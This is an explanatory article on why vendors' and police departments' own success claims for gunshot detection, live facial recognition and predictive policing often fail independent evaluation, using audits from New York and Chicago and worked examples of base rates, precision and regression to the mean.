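# Why deployers' own success claims for AI systems often fail independent evaluation

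## What a success claim says and who checks it

A success claim is a statement, usually with a number in it, that an organisation publishes to show that an artificial intelligence (AI) system it sells or uses works. For example, a police force counts the arrests that followed from a face-matching camera, a company puts the accuracy of its gunshot detector at 97%, and developers of large AI models publish the results of their own safety tests. When outside evaluators check such claims, they often find that the benefit is smaller, or that the number measures something other than what most readers thought. In New York, a gunshot detection system met its 90% contract target in most boroughs, but the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* found that police confirmed a shooting after only 8% to 20% of its alerts in the months sampled. Both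 figures were counted correctly; they differ because the target was based on shootings the system missed, while the auditors measured the share of alerts that police confirmed.

Police technology is a good place to study this gap because outsiders have been evaluating some of it for decades. The vendor is the company that builds and sells a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. In policing these are nearly always separate organisations, but a frontier AI company is often both.

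### Cameras, microphones and maps

Closed-circuit television (CCTV) is the oldest of the three technologies with a long evaluation record. Cameras cover a street or a car park and send pictures to a control room, a recorder or both. Staff either watch the live picture and call for help when they see trouble (active monitoring) or look at the footage only after an event (passive monitoring). How CCTV might reduce crime is not well established. *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (College of Policing, 2015) lists seven possible mechanisms, including a greater fear of getting caught and more people using the street, but tests none of them.

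Most CCTV studies concern cameras without AI. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) pooled 76 studies, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* dates to between 1977 and 2017. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) counts 54 of the 76 in which people watched the screens live. Findings about "CCTV" are therefore mostly about cameras combined with human monitoring. Software that monitors the footage is newer. In live facial recognition, as British Transport Police describe it, officers draw up a watchlist of wanted people, and an algorithm compares passing faces with the list. When the algorithm raises an alert for a possible match, an officer looks at the picture and the person and decides whether to speak to them.

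ShotSpotter, an acoustic gunshot detection system, is used in more than 180 cities. It has about 20 to 25 microphones per square mile, according to the City and County of San Francisco (2021). The system locates a bang by comparing when the sound reaches different microphones, and a classifier (software that sorts sounds into types) then labels it as a probable gunshot or another sound. The classifier can mistake fireworks, backfiring cars and helicopters for gunshots, according to the Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority's *Police Technology*, so a human reviewer at the company listens to the recording and confirms or changes the label. If the reviewer hears a gunshot, the company alerts the police, who send a patrol to the location. *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions*, from the vendor, SoundThinking, puts the time from shot to alert at under 60 seconds. Reviewers disagree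 with the classifier about 10% of the time, according to company figures in a news report carried by the National Criminal Justice Association. Any accuracy figure for "the system" therefore covers both the software and the reviewers.

Place-based crime prediction uses past records to map where crimes are likely to happen next. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), part of the proceedings of an American workshop, describes an early tool based on an idea from seismology. Just as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely, a burglary makes other burglaries nearby more likely for a while, either because the same burglars come back or because whatever let them in is still there. The software marks boxes of 500 by 500 feet where the risk is high, and police patrol them or park a car there. Other tools also consider weekdays, holidays and sporting events, or physical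 features such as late-night petrol stations. The map depends on which records the model learns from, because arrests partly reflect where police already go and emergency calls partly reflect who is willing to call.

### Accuracy, response, outcome

The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* contains three different claims about fixed face-matching cameras the force ran in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. The force reported one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by, 173 arrests, and a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the same period a year earlier.

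The false-alert figure is an accuracy claim, meaning that the device gives correct answers. The arrests are a response claim, meaning that the organisation does more, or acts faster or better, because it has the device. The fall in crime is an outcome claim. Outcomes such as less crime and fewer injuries are presumably why organisations buy the equipment, but outcome claims are the hardest of the three to demonstrate.

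A system can succeed at one of these levels and do nothing at another. Gaffney and colleagues describe British control rooms whose staff watched crimes happen on screen but had no direct line to the police, so they dialled 999 and got no priority. The cameras worked but hardly changed the response. In Philadelphia, the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe and a colleague found that for two weeks after a shooting, the chance of another within 400 feet was 33% higher than expected. The pattern was real and usable for prediction, but Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that the project still failed to prevent repeat shootings, mainly because police resources were too thin. Similarly, a patrol that reaches a street corner two minutes sooner has improved its response, but the outcome is the same if the gunman left three minutes before it arrived and nobody was hurt.

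The inference also fails in the other direction. A dummy camera detects nothing, but it may deter a thief who thinks it is real.

Research has overwhelmingly focused on the accuracy level, at least for crime prediction. Youngsub Lee of University College London and colleagues selected 161 studies with numerical results from the literature. In 155 of them, researchers only checked whether an algorithm run on old data would have picked the right places, and no officers acted on its predictions.

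### Detection rate, precision and the base rate

Even a pure accuracy claim can mislead, because "accurate" has at least two meanings. Suppose a gunshot detector picks up 10,000 loud bangs a year in each of two districts. It raises an alert for 90% of the gunshots and for 5% of everything else. (All the numbers here are invented.)

| | Busy district | Quiet district |
|---|---|---|
| Gunshots | 1,000 | 100 |
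| Other loud bangs | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| True alerts (90% of gunshots) | 900 | 90 |
| False alerts (5% of other bangs) | 450 | 495 |
| All alerts | 1,350 | 585 |

The detection rate is the share of real events that the system catches. It is 900 out of 1,000 in the busy district and 90 out of 100 in the quiet one, so 90% in both. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and here the districts part company: 900 out of 1,350 is 67%, while 90 out of 585 is 15%. The detector is identical. What differs is the base rate, which is how common gunshots are among the bangs before any system comes into it (10% in one district, 1% in the other). Writing *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the share of other bangs that cause an alert,

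$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

As *b* shrinks, the true alerts in the numerator shrink with it, but the number of false alerts hardly changes, since nearly every bang is now something else. The vendor can still honestly advertise 90%, even though about five in six call-outs in the quiet district will be for nothing. At a base rate of one in a thousand, precision falls below 2%.

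Something similar probably happened with face matching in London. British Transport Police ran their own pilot at railway stations in 2026, using an algorithm from NEC, which also supplies the Croydon system. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports more than 500,000 scanned faces, one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The error rate per face was about the same as in Croydon, where there was also one error but 173 arrests. The most likely explanation is that very few people on the watchlist passed through the stations. A poor detection rate would produce the same figures, though, and counts of alerts and arrests can't distinguish between the two explanations because they leave out any wanted person the system missed.

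Deployers can also make an error rate look small, whether or not they intend to, by dividing by a large number. Police in Western Australia reported nine wrong alerts from 1,380,882 scanned faces and called this an error rate of 0.00065%, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Civil Liberties Australia disputes the calculation. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) gives the total number of alerts as 292, which means about 3% of alerts were wrong. That rate is still respectable, but it is nearly 5,000 times the published one, and it is the rate that matters to someone an officer has just stopped.

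The invented table also assumes we know which bangs were gunshots, which real evaluators seldom do. Police often arrive and find no casings, no victim and no witness. Such an alert is unconfirmed but not necessarily false, since somebody may have fired into the air and driven off. Both sides tend to blur this distinction. SoundThinking gives a false positive rate of under 0.5%, but the rate is "customer-reported", so an alert presumably counts as correct unless a police department says otherwise. EFF's *Gunshot Detection*, by contrast, illustrates its concern about false positives with a Chicago finding that under 10% of alerts led to evidence of a gun crime. The true precision lies somewhere in the very wide range between these two readings.

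### What would have happened anyway

Outcome claims are hard to check for a different reason. Crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5%, but the effect of the cameras is the difference between the crime that occurred and the crime that would have occurred without them. Nobody can observe this second quantity, the counterfactual. The press release uses last year's figure in its place and gives no comparison area. Crime may have been falling across London. The force chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and places chosen after an unusually bad spell tend to improve anyway. The cameras also ran only when officers were present, so some of the fall, if the pilot caused any of it, could be due to the officers. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* mentions that the police have also credited facial recognition with London's record-low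 murder rate. The same problems are greater there, because even more factors can affect crime across a whole city.

Study designs differ in how well they estimate the missing quantity. In a randomised trial, chance decides which places get the technology. Given enough places, the two groups start out alike except for chance differences, and a statistician can work out how large a difference chance alone would plausibly produce. But a trial with few places or rare crimes has low statistical power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real effect, so a finding of "no significant effect" from such a trial is weak evidence that the technology does nothing.

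A quasi-experiment compares treated and untreated places without random assignment. Researchers may match each camera site with a similar street elsewhere, or use an outside event that put cameras in one place and not another. Both approaches assume that crime would have followed the same trend in the two places without the cameras. Piza and colleagues describe the usual threat to this assumption, which is that authorities install cameras for reasons connected with crime, and researchers can't see all of those reasons. A plain before-and-after figure has no comparison place, so it can be right only if nothing else changed. Piza and colleagues cite an earlier count in which more than 55% of studies of public surveillance lacked a comparison with a similar untreated area, and they exclude such studies from their review.

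An evaluation also depends on what the untreated places get. For crime prediction, Ratcliffe said that "the comparison point is not no policing". A sergeant who sends extra officers to a rough corner is already making predictions, and software has to make better ones. No study design can fix a bad outcome measure. The College of Policing notes that cameras can raise *recorded* crime by revealing offences that would otherwise go unreported, so a camera scheme that works could look in police statistics as if it had backfired.

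### Degrees of independence, and who gains

An evaluation is independent when neither the vendor nor the deployer controls its question, data, method or publication. Few evaluations meet all four conditions. In a self-report, such as the Croydon release, the deployer controls all four. When a vendor commissions an audit, the auditor may be free to choose the method, but the vendor has picked the question and often supplies the data. Public auditors choose their own questions and publish what they like, but they generally work from the deployer's records and miss whatever those records leave out. Outside researchers who gather their own data, from sources such as hospital admissions or victim surveys, come closest to full independence, but their work is slow and expensive.

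The word "independent" is used loosely for evaluations in the middle of this range. SoundThinking applies it to a privacy audit by the Policing Project at New York University, which the New York City Comptroller notes was done at the company's request. British Transport Police apply it to a laboratory test of their face-matching algorithm that two other police forces commissioned. Such work can still be useful. The New York University team reported a small possibility that the sensors could pick up voices, and it recommended changes that the company says it has adopted. But a sponsor who chooses the question can choose one likely to have a favorable answer, and even a careful laboratory test of an algorithm cannot show whether crime fell.

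The vendor has the most obvious interest in claiming success. New York had paid $45.4 million for ShotSpotter by June 2023, and the contract was coming up for renewal. EFF quotes a ShotSpotter analyst who testified that the accuracy guarantee came from "our sales and marketing department, not our engineers".

Deployers have already spent the money, and a good result vindicates whoever approved the purchase. Piza and colleagues quote an older explanation that Britain was enthusiastic about CCTV because officials expected to gain from "being seen to be doing something". Central funding can add to that enthusiasm. Gaffney and colleagues report that money earmarked for cameras encouraged bids from places that may not have needed any. A bad result doesn't always do a deployer much harm, either. Liang's article on the rail pilot, for example, is about London expanding the technology.

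Critics gain when a system fails. Big Brother Watch, a British group that has backed a court case against police face matching, called the interim figures from the rail pilot "laughable" in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The pilot had produced one false alert and no correct ones from over 330,000 faces. That is fair evidence that the pilot was a poor use of money, but it doesn't show that the software often misidentifies people.

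Auditors and academics also have stakes in the result, though less obvious ones. A comptroller's office exists to find waste, and an audit that finds none gets no press coverage. Researchers need publishable results, which probably favours striking findings, whether positive or negative. Many also need a police department to share data for their next study, which gives them a reason to be tactful.

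## Figures that vendors and police departments publish about themselves

SoundThinking's best-known figure is that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate, with a false positive rate of about 0.5%. The figure comes from customer complaints, although most readers would probably assume it comes from tests with live gunfire and fireworks near the sensors.

### How ShotSpotter gets to 97%

The fullest account of the method is Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which the company (then called ShotSpotter) commissioned. The procedure is roughly this:

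1. The company sends an alert to the police and logs it.
2. If the police department thinks the system made a mistake, someone there may report it.
3. The company reviews the report and decides whether there was an error, and of what kind.
4. Every alert without an accepted error counts as correct.

An alert without gunfire is a false positive. The company also accepts reports that the system detected real gunfire but sent no alert, missed it altogether, or placed it more than 25 metres from the correct location. It rejects a report if the customer was wrong, or if someone fired indoors, outside the coverage area or with a small-calibre weapon. Edgeworth gives the cut-off for small calibre as 25 millimetres, which would exclude every ordinary handgun, rifle and shotgun. This is presumably a mistake for .25 inches and probably didn't affect the results, but the following year's edition repeats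 it.

The company sent out 146,804 alerts in 2019, 233,966 in 2020 and 291,726 in 2021. Edgeworth put accuracy over the three years at 97.69% and false positives at 0.36%, or about 2,400 false alerts among 672,496. The remaining errors, nearly 2%, all concern real gunfire and outnumber the false alerts by more than five to one. This could mean that false alerts are rare, or that customers seldom report them. Police find out about a missed shooting when a victim turns up in hospital, but officers who reach a quiet street and find nothing have only an unconfirmed alert, with no definite error to report.

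Edgeworth compared the monthly scorecards that customers receive with the underlying data, recalculated the percentages and got the same answers. Because uneven reporting could distort the result, it also recalculated accuracy without the clients that reported possible errors least often. For 2019, accuracy fell from 97.39% to 97.03% without the bottom 5% of clients, and to 96.65% without the bottom 10%. In a second test, Edgeworth kept these clients but assumed that they should have reported as often as the client at the 5th or 10th percentile, and that every extra report would have been a genuine error. Accuracy again fell by less than 1%. Edgeworth concluded that differences in reporting had little effect on the accuracy rate.

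An auditor may well be right that excluding cities that report no errors barely changes a vendor's published error rate, but this doesn't show that the rate is accurate. In an invented example, ten cities each receive 10,000 alerts, of which 2,000 are false. Nine cities report one in fifty of their false alerts, or 40 each, and the tenth reports none. The company receives 360 reports for 100,000 alerts and publishes a false positive rate of 0.36%. If an auditor excludes the tenth city, the rate rises only to 0.40% (360 reports for 90,000 alerts), although 20% of the alerts are false in both cases.

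The check compares clients with one another, so it can only pick up under-reporting that is worse in some places than in others. If officers everywhere say nothing about empty streets, every client's figure is too low by a similar factor, and dropping some clients changes nothing. With *r* for the reported rate, *f* for the true share of alerts that are false, and *s* for the share of false alerts that clients report and the company accepts,

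$$r = f\,s$$

The audit measures *r* and has no information about *s*. A reported rate of 0.4% is compatible with any of these:

| Share of false alerts reported and accepted | True share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|
| All | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 4% |
| 1 in 50 | 20% |
| 1 in 200 | 80% |

To find out which row is closest to the truth, someone would have to investigate a random sample of alerts or make test noises of known origin. The available evidence about *s* isn't encouraging. *The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter* (Matthews, Murray and Dean, 2022) cites official figures showing that Chicago police found no evidence of a gun crime after 45,620 alerts in 2020 and the first half of 2021. That is about nineteen times the number of false positives the company accepted from all its clients in three years. Many of those unconfirmed alerts were surely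 real gunfire, but hardly any of them can have been counted as errors in the accuracy figure.

Campaign Zero, a group that wants cities to drop ShotSpotter, says Chicago reported no false positives for six months in 2021. In its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims*, ShotSpotter's maker, SoundThinking, calls the criticism "Not true" but doesn't dispute the six months. It replies that customers normally report errors and don't confirm correct alerts, and that they have an incentive to report errors because they pay lower fees if accuracy drops below the 90% set in the contract. That incentive looks weak. A typical department reports errors in 2.3% of alerts and would have to report about four times as many before it got any money back. Officers also can't report a false alert if they don't know it was false.

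Missed shootings have the same problem. SoundThinking often says that more than 80% of gunfire never leads to a 911 call. If so, police won't hear about most of the shootings that the sensors miss, and can't report those either. Type Investigations (2024) found that the system routinely missed shootings inside its coverage area in Chicago.

The company's evidence is also somewhat circular. Its 80% figure comes from a Brookings Institution estimate that itself used ShotSpotter data. Critics objected that the estimate treats every alert as a gunshot. SoundThinking replied that virtually every alert is one, citing the 97% figure. But that figure is reliable only if customers report false alerts, which the critics doubt.

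Matthews and colleagues argue that complaints are no substitute for testing. They would apply IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking critical software, under which the testers choose their own tests, report without the developer's approval and have a budget the developer doesn't control. Two of the three work for a firm that does this kind of checking, so they may be inclined to recommend it. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, also says that the company's accuracy claims have no legitimate scientific basis. Its author heads forensic science at the public defender's office in Cook County, which includes Chicago, and may be influenced by the office's duty to its clients. Still, when Campaign Zero said that the company had never published validation tests, the company responded by citing the Edgeworth figure again and the share of customers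 it keeps.

The first Edgeworth audit came out in July 2021 with another commissioned report, which attacked a study of Chicago by the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal group. Edgeworth Analytics argued that the study was misleading because its data were too incomplete to show, on their own, how well ShotSpotter works. The objection is fair, but it applies at least as well to customer complaints.

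The 97% figure has not changed since then, but the period it is said to cover has. ShotSpotter gave it for "the last two years", and later versions of the claim say three years or four. In mid-2026, SoundThinking's FAQ still dated the figure to 2019–2021, and its product page gave no date. The latest audit in the series appears to be Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which found 97.63% accuracy and 0.36% false positives among 270,367 alerts in 2022. (A footnote that excludes some clients gives 276,132 alerts, more than the total.) SoundThinking (2024) sent New York monthly accuracy rates up to June 2024, but only for that city. The company-wide claim published in 2026 therefore rests on data from 2022 at the latest.

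### Falls in crime after a purchase

PredPol, which sold earthquake-inspired crime prediction software, advertised crime figures from a pilot in Atlanta. In July 2013, the city's police began using the software for 90 days in two of their six zones, targeting burglary, car theft and robbery. According to Police Chief Magazine's *Technology Talk*, crime fell by 8% and 9% in those zones compared with the previous 90 days, and rose by 1% to 8% in the others. The department then bought the software for the whole city, partly because of these results and partly, according to Santa Cruz Tech Beat (2014), because of its review of the science behind the software.

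A before-and-after figure can show an improvement even when the product does nothing. The least intuitive reason is regression to the mean. Suppose ten districts each average 100 burglaries a year, and the underlying rate never changes. Chance alone typically moves each year's count up or down by about 10 (the standard deviation), so the worst district in any given year will have around 115. If the police chief sends new software to that district because of its high count, burglaries there can be expected to return to 100 the next year, a fall of 13%, even if the software has no effect.

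Real districts differ from one another, so the worst one is usually worse for lasting reasons as well as by bad luck. If μ is the average across districts, *x* is this year's count in one of them and ρ is the correlation between one year's counts and the next, a simple model gives the expected count next year as

$$\mu + \rho\,(x-\mu)$$

If the average is 100, the chosen district had 150, and ρ is 0.8, the expected next count is 140, which is still high but about 7% lower. Shorter periods contain fewer crimes, so chance affects their counts more, which makes a 90-day baseline riskier than a full year.

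How much of this applies to Atlanta depends on how the department chose its two zones. If it chose them after a bad spring, some of the drop in crime would have happened anyway. The pilot was still better than most claims of this type because it had four other zones for comparison. Crime rose in those zones, so a citywide decline or a quiet season can't explain the drop in the two pilot zones. But with only six zones, two chosen at random would have the best results one time in fifteen even if the software did nothing. Some burglars may also have moved to neighboring zones, which would make the gap between the zones larger than the benefit to the city.

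The numbers also changed between publications. PredPol's *Atlanta crime rate reduced by 19% with Predictive Policing* (2014) reports falls of 7% and 9%, and rises of 4% to 9% in the other zones, except for one that stayed flat. These differences are small and may come from a different cut of the data. However, a PredPol press release, *Predictive Policing Technology Dramatically Reducing Crime in Large & Small Communities*, describes the 19% in the headline as the drop "five months after deployment", without giving the change in the rest of the city over the same period. From November 2013 every zone had the software, so there was no longer a part of the city without it to compare against.

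Without a comparison area, a product's effect can't be separated from the existing trend. Decaturish's *Smart fighting* (2014) reports that crime in Atlanta fell by 33% between 2002 and 2013, against 14% nationally. Atlanta's decline works out to between 3% and 4% a year, and nearly all of it came before the police had PredPol. That rate is too slow to account for a 19% drop, but the vendor of any product the city bought in those years could have claimed credit for part of the decline.

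Vendors also choose which results to advertise. The same press release cites a 20% drop in "predicted crimes" in one Los Angeles division from January 2013 to January 2014, a day without crime there the next month, and drops of 32% in burglary and 20% in vehicle theft in Alhambra, California, since January 2013. The periods and types of crime differ between the two places. Suppose 60 departments buy a useless product, and crime in each one varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10% a year. One or two of them will see a fall of more than 20%. If the vendor can also pick among burglary, car theft and robbery, and the three vary independently, there will be about four such falls to put in a press release. The vendor can make the product look effective without inventing any figures, just by leaving out the other results.

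The R Street Institute, an American think tank, still cited the Atlanta numbers as an encouraging early result in a 2026 review, but it contrasted them with weaker findings from more rigorous tests. In one of these, an analysis in Plainfield, New Jersey, the predictions almost never matched reported crimes.

On an older page of rebuttals, SoundThinking, which sells the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, cites a 27% reduction in shootings in Manchester. It also cites early 2024 figures from Jacksonville, where ShotSpotter alerts were down nearly 25% and murders nearly 30% from the year before. On the same page, the company says it chooses coverage areas based on past gunfire and homicides. Violence in areas chosen this way would tend to fall even without the system, through regression to the mean. It is also odd to count a fall in alerts as a success when the product's main selling point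 is that it reveals more gunfire, because a rise can then be credited to finding unreported shootings and a fall to reducing crime.

Some police departments make more careful claims. In December 2026, Phoenix renewed its contract for FireFLY, a rival gunshot detector, for up to $6.1 million over five years. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) quotes police commander Gabriel Lopez as saying that crime had dropped where the sensors are. But Lopez admitted that there were too many variables to credit FireFLY, since the city had also opened two real-time crime centres in the past few years. He made a more specific claim about response times, citing an internal evaluation which found that they had fallen from 18 minutes to 12 in the targeted areas. That claim is easier to believe, though it still rests on a before-and-after comparison.

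### Successes without a count of failures

When PredPol announced that police in Norcross, Georgia, had started using its software, it cited several arrests on the first day, including that of a burglar caught in the act. The company's Atlanta post quotes an officer who calls the software "the perfect ally". There is no reason to doubt the arrests or the officer's enthusiasm, but police in Norcross presumably also made arrests on days without PredPol, and a press release is unlikely to mention departments where the first day produced no notable arrests.

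SoundThinking makes a much stronger case for itself, because its examples involve wounded people. On its product page, the company reports how many victims police found and helped after alerts: 101 in Oakland in 2020, 179 in Albuquerque over 11 months, 112 in Las Vegas in 2023, and 400 in Chicago over five years. If even a few of them would otherwise have died, that is a serious benefit that critics who count only arrests and shell casings will miss.

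Such counts can change meaning when a company repeats them. The Oakland entry in the 2024 reply to Campaign Zero says that "a vast majority (how many?)" of the incidents had no matching 911 call, apparently with an editor's query left in. Two years later, SoundThinking's *Gunshot Detection Technology* describes all 101 as "found without a 9-1-1 call". Another of its pages says that police kept the 101 alive "due to ShotSpotter alerts". So a count of surviving victims, most of whom nobody had called about, has become a count of lives the product saved. The company also describes the 46% reduction in a Cincinnati study in one place as a fall in gun assaults relative to comparison areas, and in another as a fall in "violent crime".

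A count of successes is also hard to interpret without the total number of alerts. Chicago had about 50,000 alerts in the 18 months that Matthews and colleagues cite. At that rate, it would have had about 167,000 in five years, or roughly 400 for each victim found. That might still be worth it, since an ambulance service also makes many trips for each life it saves. To judge whether it is, a city would also need to know how many victims the system missed, and how many of the 400 it found would have survived anyway because a neighbour called a minute later.

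Hecke (2026), in *Study: ShotSpotter may have saved 49 lives a year in Chicago*, describes an outside estimate from a working paper by researchers at the University of Chicago, Duke and Clemson. They compared victims on either side of the borders between police districts with and without the system. Victims on the ShotSpotter side were less likely to die, a difference that would amount to about 49 fewer deaths a year. The difference could be due to chance, and the researchers calculate that it would take about 87 years of Chicago data to settle the matter by the usual statistical standards. They still think the contract was probably worth the money, because it cost about $9 million a year and the federal government values preventing one death at $13.6 million. They put the probability that the benefits exceeded the costs between 70% and 99.6%, but the top figure assumes that the system didn't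 cause any extra shootings.

SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate that its gunshot detection system helps to save about 85 victims a year. Chicago's police count only about 80 victims a year *found* through alerts. Both numbers can be right if many of the people saved were victims whom police would have heard about anyway but reached sooner because of an alert. In that case, the police count of found victims is not evidence for the estimate of 85.

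Some of SoundThinking's replies to critics are good. It points out that a study of whole counties is weak evidence about a system that covers 3.1% of St. Louis County, and that failing to find casings doesn't prove that nobody fired. Other replies change the subject. SoundThinking answers the finding that only 9% to 11% of Chicago alerts led to evidence of a gun crime by asking what a life is worth. It answers the charge that ShotSpotter doesn't reduce gun violence with "Wrong expectation", but on the same page it lists three studies in which gun violence or assaults fell. It also argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. A recording is evidence, and someone else could listen to it, but if an alert counts as proof that it was correct, no police record could ever show that it was wrong.

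SoundThinking also cites a 99% renewal rate, saying customers renew because "the system works". Renewals would be strong evidence if departments measured the system's performance before they signed, but most of the information they have comes from complaints they sent in themselves. Chicago let its contract lapse in September 2024, and SoundThinking says 72% of voters have since asked to have gunshot detection back. On November 18, 2026, the city council voted 43 to 7 to get a contract finalised within 30 days.

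## Audits of police records on gunshot alerts

SoundThinking's accuracy figure depends on police departments telling the company about its mistakes. Auditors in New York and Chicago instead checked what officers had recorded after each alert. In both cities, police had confirmed only a small minority of alerts as gunfire, although many of the others could have been real.

### New York's contract score

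New York's police began using ShotSpotter in 2015, and by 2024 they had more than 2,000 sensors covering about 90 square miles. When the department renewed its contract in 2021, it added a performance target. The system should detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the covered areas and locate it to within 25 metres, leaving aside guns with silencers and small-calibre rounds. This is a target for the detection rate. But the audit that the New York City Comptroller published in June 2024 shows that the department and the company calculated the score like this:

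$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{published alerts}}{\text{published alerts} + \text{missed} + \text{false negatives}}$$

Published alerts are all the alerts the company sent to the police. Missed incidents are confirmed outdoor shootings that the sensors didn't pick up. False negatives are shootings that the sensors picked up but the company's software or reviewers dismissed as some other noise. The company supplies the number of alerts, and the police tell it about missed incidents and false negatives.

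This formula counts all alerts in the numerator, whereas a true detection rate would count only correct ones. A firework that triggers an alert therefore counts as a detected gunshot. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, and the police knew of 25 missed incidents and 5 false negatives, so the score was 105 ÷ 135, or 78%. If the company had sent 165 more alerts that month, all of them false, the score would have been 270 ÷ 300, or 90%, and the company would have met the target without detecting any more shootings. The score reaches 90% once there are nine alerts, correct or not, for every shooting that the police know the system failed to report.

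The formula also applies different standards to alerts and misses. A missed shooting counts only if the police have confirmed it, but an alert counts without any confirmation. A fairer comparison would use confirmed shootings on both sides. The auditors don't give the number of confirmed alerts for Manhattan that February. If it was 20% of the total, which was the highest share in any month they sampled, there were 21 confirmed alerts and 30 known failures, and the score would have been 41% instead of 78%. (This was Manhattan's worst month of 2022, and the other boroughs did better.)

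The formula gives the company a reason to send doubtful alerts. If a reviewer hears a bang that could be a gun or a firework, sending an alert raises the score either way. Dismissing the sound lowers the score if the police later confirm a shooting, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024), the press release for the audit, calls this a strong incentive to over-report.

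It is less clear how much the incentive affects reviewers' decisions. The penalty is modest. The company owes the city two weeks' fees for a borough if its performance there falls short in at least two months of a quarter. False alerts also annoy the customer, who decides whether to renew the contract, and reviewers dismiss most of the sounds the sensors pick up.

Manhattan scored below 90% in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022, but all five boroughs scored above 90% from January to June 2023. In those six months, the police confirmed only 8% to 13% of alerts as shootings, compared with 20% in July 2022 and 17% in September 2022. Over-reporting would produce this pattern. However, the company says it moved and replaced sensors in Harlem, which could explain the better scores, and a fall in gunfire could explain the lower share of confirmed alerts. The auditors also picked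 the two months in 2022 by judgement, not at random, and warn that their results can't be projected to other periods.

In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), the New York City Comptroller complains that SoundThinking's contract has no penalties for false alerts. SoundThinking replied that it is "wholly incorrect" to say the contract has no penalties for poor performance. The contract does have such penalties, but the reply doesn't answer the complaint, because the formula doesn't count false alerts as poor performance. New York's police therefore gain nothing financially by reporting a false alert, which weakens the company's argument that customers have an incentive to report its errors.

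The score's name adds to the confusion. SoundThinking (2025) describes the target as a "90% accuracy rate" and says that the system averaged 94% in 2024. A system could score 94% with almost any level of precision, but many readers would take the figure to mean that 94 out of 100 alerts were real gunfire.

### One month of alerts in New York

The auditors looked most closely at June 2023. Officers responded to 940 alerts, with these results:

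| Outcome recorded by police | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded (for example, firecrackers) | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |

Police count an alert as confirmed if they find a gun, ballistic evidence, video, a victim or a witness, if they make an arrest at the scene, or if somebody also called 911 to report the shooting.

Officers spent an average of 20 minutes on each unfounded alert and 32 minutes on each unconfirmed one, a total of 426.9 hours, which the auditors describe as potential waste. Over a year, that would be about 5,100 hours, the work of two or three full-time officers, or about five if officers respond in pairs. Paying them would cost fairly little compared with the contract, which is worth more than $7 million a year. The estimate is also rough, because the closing time in the records isn't always when the officers left.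 And if an unconfirmed alert was real gunfire, sending someone to look wasn't necessarily a waste.

The audit also found that gunshot alerts save less time than claimed. Police arrived an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots fired outdoors, a difference of 1 minute 38 seconds. The claimed difference of 5 minutes came from comparing gunshot alerts with all "critical" 911 calls, which include burglaries and robberies. The police objected that the auditors' figure is too low because people often hesitate before calling. This is a fair point, but the figure also leaves out the 43 seconds the company takes to send an alert. Measured from the shot, the advantage is therefore 55 seconds plus the caller's delay, which is unknown.

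Nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, or 27%. Without the system, the police might have heard about these shootings, about one a day, late or not at all. This is probably the best evidence for the system in the audit. A 911 call is one of the things that can turn an alert into a confirmed shooting, so confirmed shootings are more likely than other gunfire to have had a call. The 27% therefore can't be used to estimate how much gunfire goes unreported overall, or to refute the company's claim that more than 80% does.

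The months in the audit don't seem to have been unusually bad. Brooklyn Defenders, a public defender organisation, obtained the police department's previously unpublished log of alerts, which goes back to 2015. The Record's *Police records show ShotSpotter is wildly inaccurate in New York City* reports that police confirmed 16% of 62,000 alerts over nine years. Gizmodo's *The NYPD's Fancy Gunshot Detector Is Almost Completely Useless* reports 16.57% and a total of more than 75,000 alerts. The totals may differ because officers didn't respond to every alert. Public defenders have an interest in discrediting ShotSpotter because prosecutors may use its evidence against their clients, but the counts come from the police. In the company's defence, Chittum's *ShotSpotter Fires Back* begins with a 2021 murder case in which an alert brought police to the scene and a company expert later testified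 at the trial. The alert was clearly useful, but one success doesn't help explain the 84% of alerts that police couldn't confirm.

### Chicago's inspector general

In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the Chicago Office of Inspector General examined dispatch records from January 2020 to May 2021. Police responded to 50,176 alerts, and the records include an outcome for 41,830 of them. In 4,556 of those cases, officers found evidence of a crime that probably involved a gun.

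That is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. The report's summary wrongly gives 9.1% as the share of the 41,830 alerts with a recorded outcome, although the correct figure appears later in the report. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* quotes the summary's sentence without correcting it, even though the correct percentage would have been slightly better for the company.

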